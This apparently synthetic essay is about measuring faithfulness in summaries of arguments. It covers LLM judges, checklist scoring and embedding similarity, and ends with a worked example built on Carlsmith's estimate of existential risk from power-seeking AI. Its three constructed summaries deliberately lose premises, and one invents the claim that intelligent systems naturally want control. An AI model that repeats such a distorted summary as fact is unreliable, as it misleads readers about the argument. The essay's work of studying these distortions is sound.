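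Comparing the answers that a summary and its source give to a set of questions catches only the omissions that someone thought to ask about. The answer to "Does Carlsmith think AI might seek power?" is yes for both his report and a summary that says AI certainly will, so the question misses the lost uncertainty. The scores also depend on what counts as an answer. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) counts a question as answered if a reader could work out the answer from the summary, which tends to produce higher scores than checking the facts themselves.

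### Scoring against a checklist

Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging a summary, in five groups of six. A model scores the summary from 1 to 10 on each question. The group on certainty covers whether the summary

- presents a tentative claim as definite;
- adds confident wording such as "proves";
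- reports probabilities at their proper size;
- drops hedges such as "may";
- keeps claims attached to the people or studies behind them;
- turns a hypothesis into an established fact.

These questions would catch most of the sharpening described so far, but four of the six test only for overconfidence. The AI-generated abstract that called Carlsmith's estimate "currently low" would clearly fail only the question about probabilities. Sheth and colleagues also average the scores within each group, so a summary with five 10s and one 1 still gets 8.5.

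On news summaries in eight languages, the full method matched human verdicts 74.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the same model answered one direct question. These figures give faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The human verdicts were about faithfulness in general, so they don't show how well the certainty questions work. *From 'May' to 'Is'* tested a measure of certainty directly, and its model-based scores matched the consensus of human raters about as well as any single rater did.

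Model judges are poor at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. Eight versions of a model judge compared each note with the transcript of the consultation. They scored the flawed note below the good one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Asking explicitly whether anything important was missing helped only a little. In a separate study of drafted patient messages, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of either.

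### How well do the scores agree with people?

Automatic checks vary widely in how well they agree with human ratings. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short hotel descriptions, found correlations of up to 0.67, and simple word overlap did better than most of the trained tools on this unfamiliar material. Model judges flagged too many errors or too few, depending on the model. They did better at ranking writers in the study by Liu and colleagues. There, they ranked the human summary above a given model's 70% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than human raters had.

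The closest test to one for alignment arguments comes from law. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) splits the issues, reasons and conclusions of court opinions into small facts and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted in a summary. Its scores correlated at 0.59 with two legal experts' ratings of 87 summaries. This was only slightly better than word overlap, which correlated at 0.54, but ARC also shows which part of the argument is missing.

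Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people tended to judge a summary by its average sentence. The paper compared people's overall verdicts with five models' judgements of each sentence. An annotator then took summaries that people had called faithful and rechecked the sentences that all five models had rejected. Depending on the collection, 50% to 89% of these sentences were unsupported. A tool can therefore agree closely with people by missing the same unsupported sentences they miss.

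### Why similarity scores stay high

A similarity score compares texts without checking any claim. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Models learn these vectors from the contexts in which words appear, so words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors if their contexts are similar. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) report that "Global warming is real" scored 0.81 against "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 against a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a funding notice with a near copy that changed "may" to "may very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating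 one of them raised it to 0.98.

Truong and colleagues retrained their model on negated and hedged sentences, and the score for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39. Retraining is less likely to help detect a missing premise, because a summary with five of Carlsmith's six premises covers the same subject as the full argument and uses mostly the same words.

### A procedure for arguments

The first step is to list the original's premises, conditions, probabilities, qualifiers and sources before anyone writes a summary, because someone who reads the summary first may list only what it contains. This step has the best evidence. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a consultation and then look for each one in the note, it flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones. The best ordinary judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. The model that made the list still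 missed most omissions, and the list may not explain the whole gain, because that model could also reason before answering and the ordinary judges could not.

The next step is to score each item as kept, weakened, strengthened or lost, and to count invented claims separately. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), annotators similarly rated the certainty and other features of 800 findings as they appeared in a scientific paper and again in a news story or tweet, so a change in the rating revealed a distortion. It is best to write the scoring rules down first. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much each detail mattered, the models' grades barely agreed beyond chance (0.18, where 1 is full agreement). With written rules, agreement was 0.66, although this was between a different pair of models grading a different set of details.

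The next step is to check whether the conclusion still follows from the remaining premises. For an argument like Carlsmith's, you can multiply the remaining probabilities. For other arguments, you can ask what someone who accepted only the remaining premises would have to believe. The reordered stories show why this step is needed. Zheng and colleagues improved on the claim-by-claim tools by more than 8% when they also checked the order of events. Nobody appears to have tested this step on premises.

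The next step is to give the summary to someone who hasn't read the original and ask them to write out the argument. Any gap between their version and the list is a loss that matters to readers. The evidence for this check is indirect. Ghafouri and Ferrara's quiz about the library article exposed missing facts, and *LongSumEval* (2026) has a model answer questions from the summary alone, replying "unanswerable" when the summary doesn't contain the answer. For a famous argument, a person new to the subject is better than a model, which may fill the gaps from its training.

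A final check, reasonable but untested, is to have the author or an informed opponent read the summary. Authors know what they meant, but Bartlett and Turner both dropped conditions when they summarised their own work, so an author's approval is not enough. An opponent has a reason to look for the step that answers their objection. Someone who rejects an argument can also defend its wording, as the commenter who corrected Yudkowsky did.

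### A worked example

The three summaries below are invented to show how the procedure works, so they are not evidence of how often real summaries fail. Each imagined writer has seen only the previous version.

> **Summary 1 (constructed).** In April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. His argument has six steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true. AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks becomes affordable (65%). There are strong incentives to build it (80%). Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%). Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage (65%). The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%). This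 disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

> **Summary 2 (constructed).** Joseph Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5%. Each step in his argument assumes the earlier ones. AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks becomes affordable (65%), and there are strong incentives to build it (80%). Some systems seek power and do serious damage (65%). This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%), which is an existential catastrophe (95%).

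> **Summary 3 (constructed).** Joseph Carlsmith's figures give a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Companies have strong incentives to build highly capable AI. Because intelligent systems naturally want control, some will seek power and could permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.

The table compares each summary with *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, not with the previous summary. When a summary includes a premise but omits its probability, the premise counts as strengthened if the summary presents it as fact, and as weakened if the summary presents it as only possible.

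| Item in the original | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable (65%) | kept | kept | lost |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them (80%) | kept | kept | strengthened |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (40%) | kept | **lost** | lost |
| 4. Some seek power, with over $1 trillion of damage (65%) | kept | weakened | strengthened |
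| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered (40%) | kept | kept | weakened |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%) | kept | kept | lost |
| 7. Each probability assumes the earlier premises | kept | kept | lost |
| 8. Overall probability of about 5% by 2070 | kept | kept | strengthened |
| 9. Readers should hold the numbers very lightly | lost | lost | lost |
| 10. Estimate made in April 2021, raised in May 2022 | kept | lost | lost |
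| **Items kept** | **9** | **6** | **0** |
| **Claims invented** | **0** | **0** | **1** |
| **Product of the probabilities given** | **5.1%** | **12.8%** | **none given** |

Summary 2 omits item 3, and this later changes the conclusion. A claim-by-claim check would find nothing wrong, but the other five probabilities multiply to 12.8%, not the stated 5%. The third writer multiplies them, assumes that the 5% was a slip and "corrects" it to 13%. Because the summary no longer mentions the difficulty of building safe systems, the writer also invents a reason for AI to seek power, which is that intelligent systems want control.

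Counting the items would not have revealed this. If Summary 2 had lost item 6 instead of item 3, it would still have kept six items, but the product would barely have changed. Checking the arithmetic would not always reveal a missing item either. If the second writer had given only Carlsmith's later estimate of above 10%, the 12.8% would have seemed to confirm it.

A reader asked to rebuild the argument from Summary 2 would have a good chance of finding the gap, either by multiplying the figures or by asking why anyone would release a system that seeks power. Restoring the sentence about safe and unsafe versions would fix both problems and add about 20 words.
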